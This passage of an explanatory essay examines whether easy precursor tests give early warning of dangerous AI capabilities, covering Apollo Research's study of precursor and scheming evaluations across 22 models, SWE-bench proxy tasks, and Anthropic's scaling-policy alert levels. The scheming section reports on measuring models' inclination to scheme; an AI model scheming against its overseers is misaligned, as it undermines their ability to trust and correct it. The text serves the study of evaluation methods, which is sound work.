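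Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models. Scores on the easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting scores on the easy scheming tests, but the hard precursor tests had no predictive value or were misleading. Apollo Research also tried 100 combinations of alarm level and scheming level for each difficulty. The combinations that missed few models were often almost trivial, for instance because hardly any model reached the scheming level.

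The hard tests failed as early warnings partly because they were too hard for models to pass before the event they were meant to precede. Many depended on one unusual insight, such as suspecting that something was altering the model's own output, and even very capable models scored zero.

Scheming scores reflect a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability. General capability correlated strongly with the precursor scores (0.82) but only moderately with the scheming scores (0.41). Squaring these correlations shows that general capability is associated with about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores and one-sixth of the variation in scheming scores. The precursor tests therefore mostly measured how capable a model was, which is a weak guide to whether it will scheme.

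This link is much looser than the one between previous-token heads and induction heads, where experiments showed that one component relies on the other. Apollo Research had only a plausible argument that scheming required the two abilities. It concluded that the tests were not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing for the dangerous capability directly where possible. It also compared finished models, so it couldn't measure a lead time.

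### Small tasks that predict a large one

Brown, Du Toit and colleagues had more encouraging results with SWE-bench in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They argued that long tasks require persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and wrote programs that generate simple tasks to test each one. Scores on an adaptability task based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and three other tasks had correlations above 0.8. One useful proxy takes about ten steps, while many of the tests it predicts take hundreds.

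A correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical error of about 31% of the standard deviation across models, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$. If SWE-bench scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions would typically be off by about 6 points. The 0.95 also comes from the best of several tasks, so the correlation would probably be lower on new models. Brown and colleagues' predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct, but their large error bars made that easier.

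The proxies predict a model's SWE-bench performance from its performance on a cheaper test. This can reduce testing costs, but forecasting an onset would still require a proxy that starts to rise while SWE-bench scores are near zero, and a measurement of how much later those scores start to rise.

### Alert levels in developers' own documents

Some developers already use a form of precursor rule to decide how to release models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards. Because these thresholds are hard to measure, the company also set score levels on easier tests. If a model scores below those levels, Anthropic can conclude that it has not crossed the capability thresholds.

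Claude Opus 4.5 just reached the alert levels on benchmark tasks in November 2025, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic defines the threshold as the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Its judgement relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom believed the model could do the whole job. Anthropic expected the model to lack the judgement and consistency to work for weeks at a time.

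Anthropic thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolds might not be far from the threshold, but it didn't say how far or give a date for crossing it. Without a deadline, nobody can classify the warning as false, and nobody can calculate its lead time because no onset was recorded. The warning prompted a closer look, as intended, but a developer can't use it to estimate how long there is to prepare.

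Anthropic also makes an early alarm more likely by testing several snapshots of a model during training and using the highest score any of them reached on each test. This is a sensible precaution, because different snapshots were better at different things. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance, so the measured score can cross an alert level slightly before the model's true ability does.

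Anthropic then committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would no longer have to decide borderline cases near this threshold. In February 2026 it adopted a new version of the policy that gives less weight to yes-or-no decisions about capability levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview later reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company withheld that model from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws, a different capability from the one behind the November alert.

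A similar problem arose with biological weapons. In a trial with experts, participants using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, but their plans still contained errors that would have made them fail. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the next threshold, but said this was less clear than it would have liked and that ruling out the threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. The judgement was difficult partly because the threshold refers to the success of a state weapons programme, and Anthropic had limited knowledge of what such programmes lack.

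In the same document, Anthropic wrote that models would probably soon solve all the well-defined, short tasks that human experts can do, while still struggling with much longer projects. The first part had nearly come true on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, when the best score reached 97%. But Anthropic didn't give a date or a score, so we can't tell whether its expectation was early or late.
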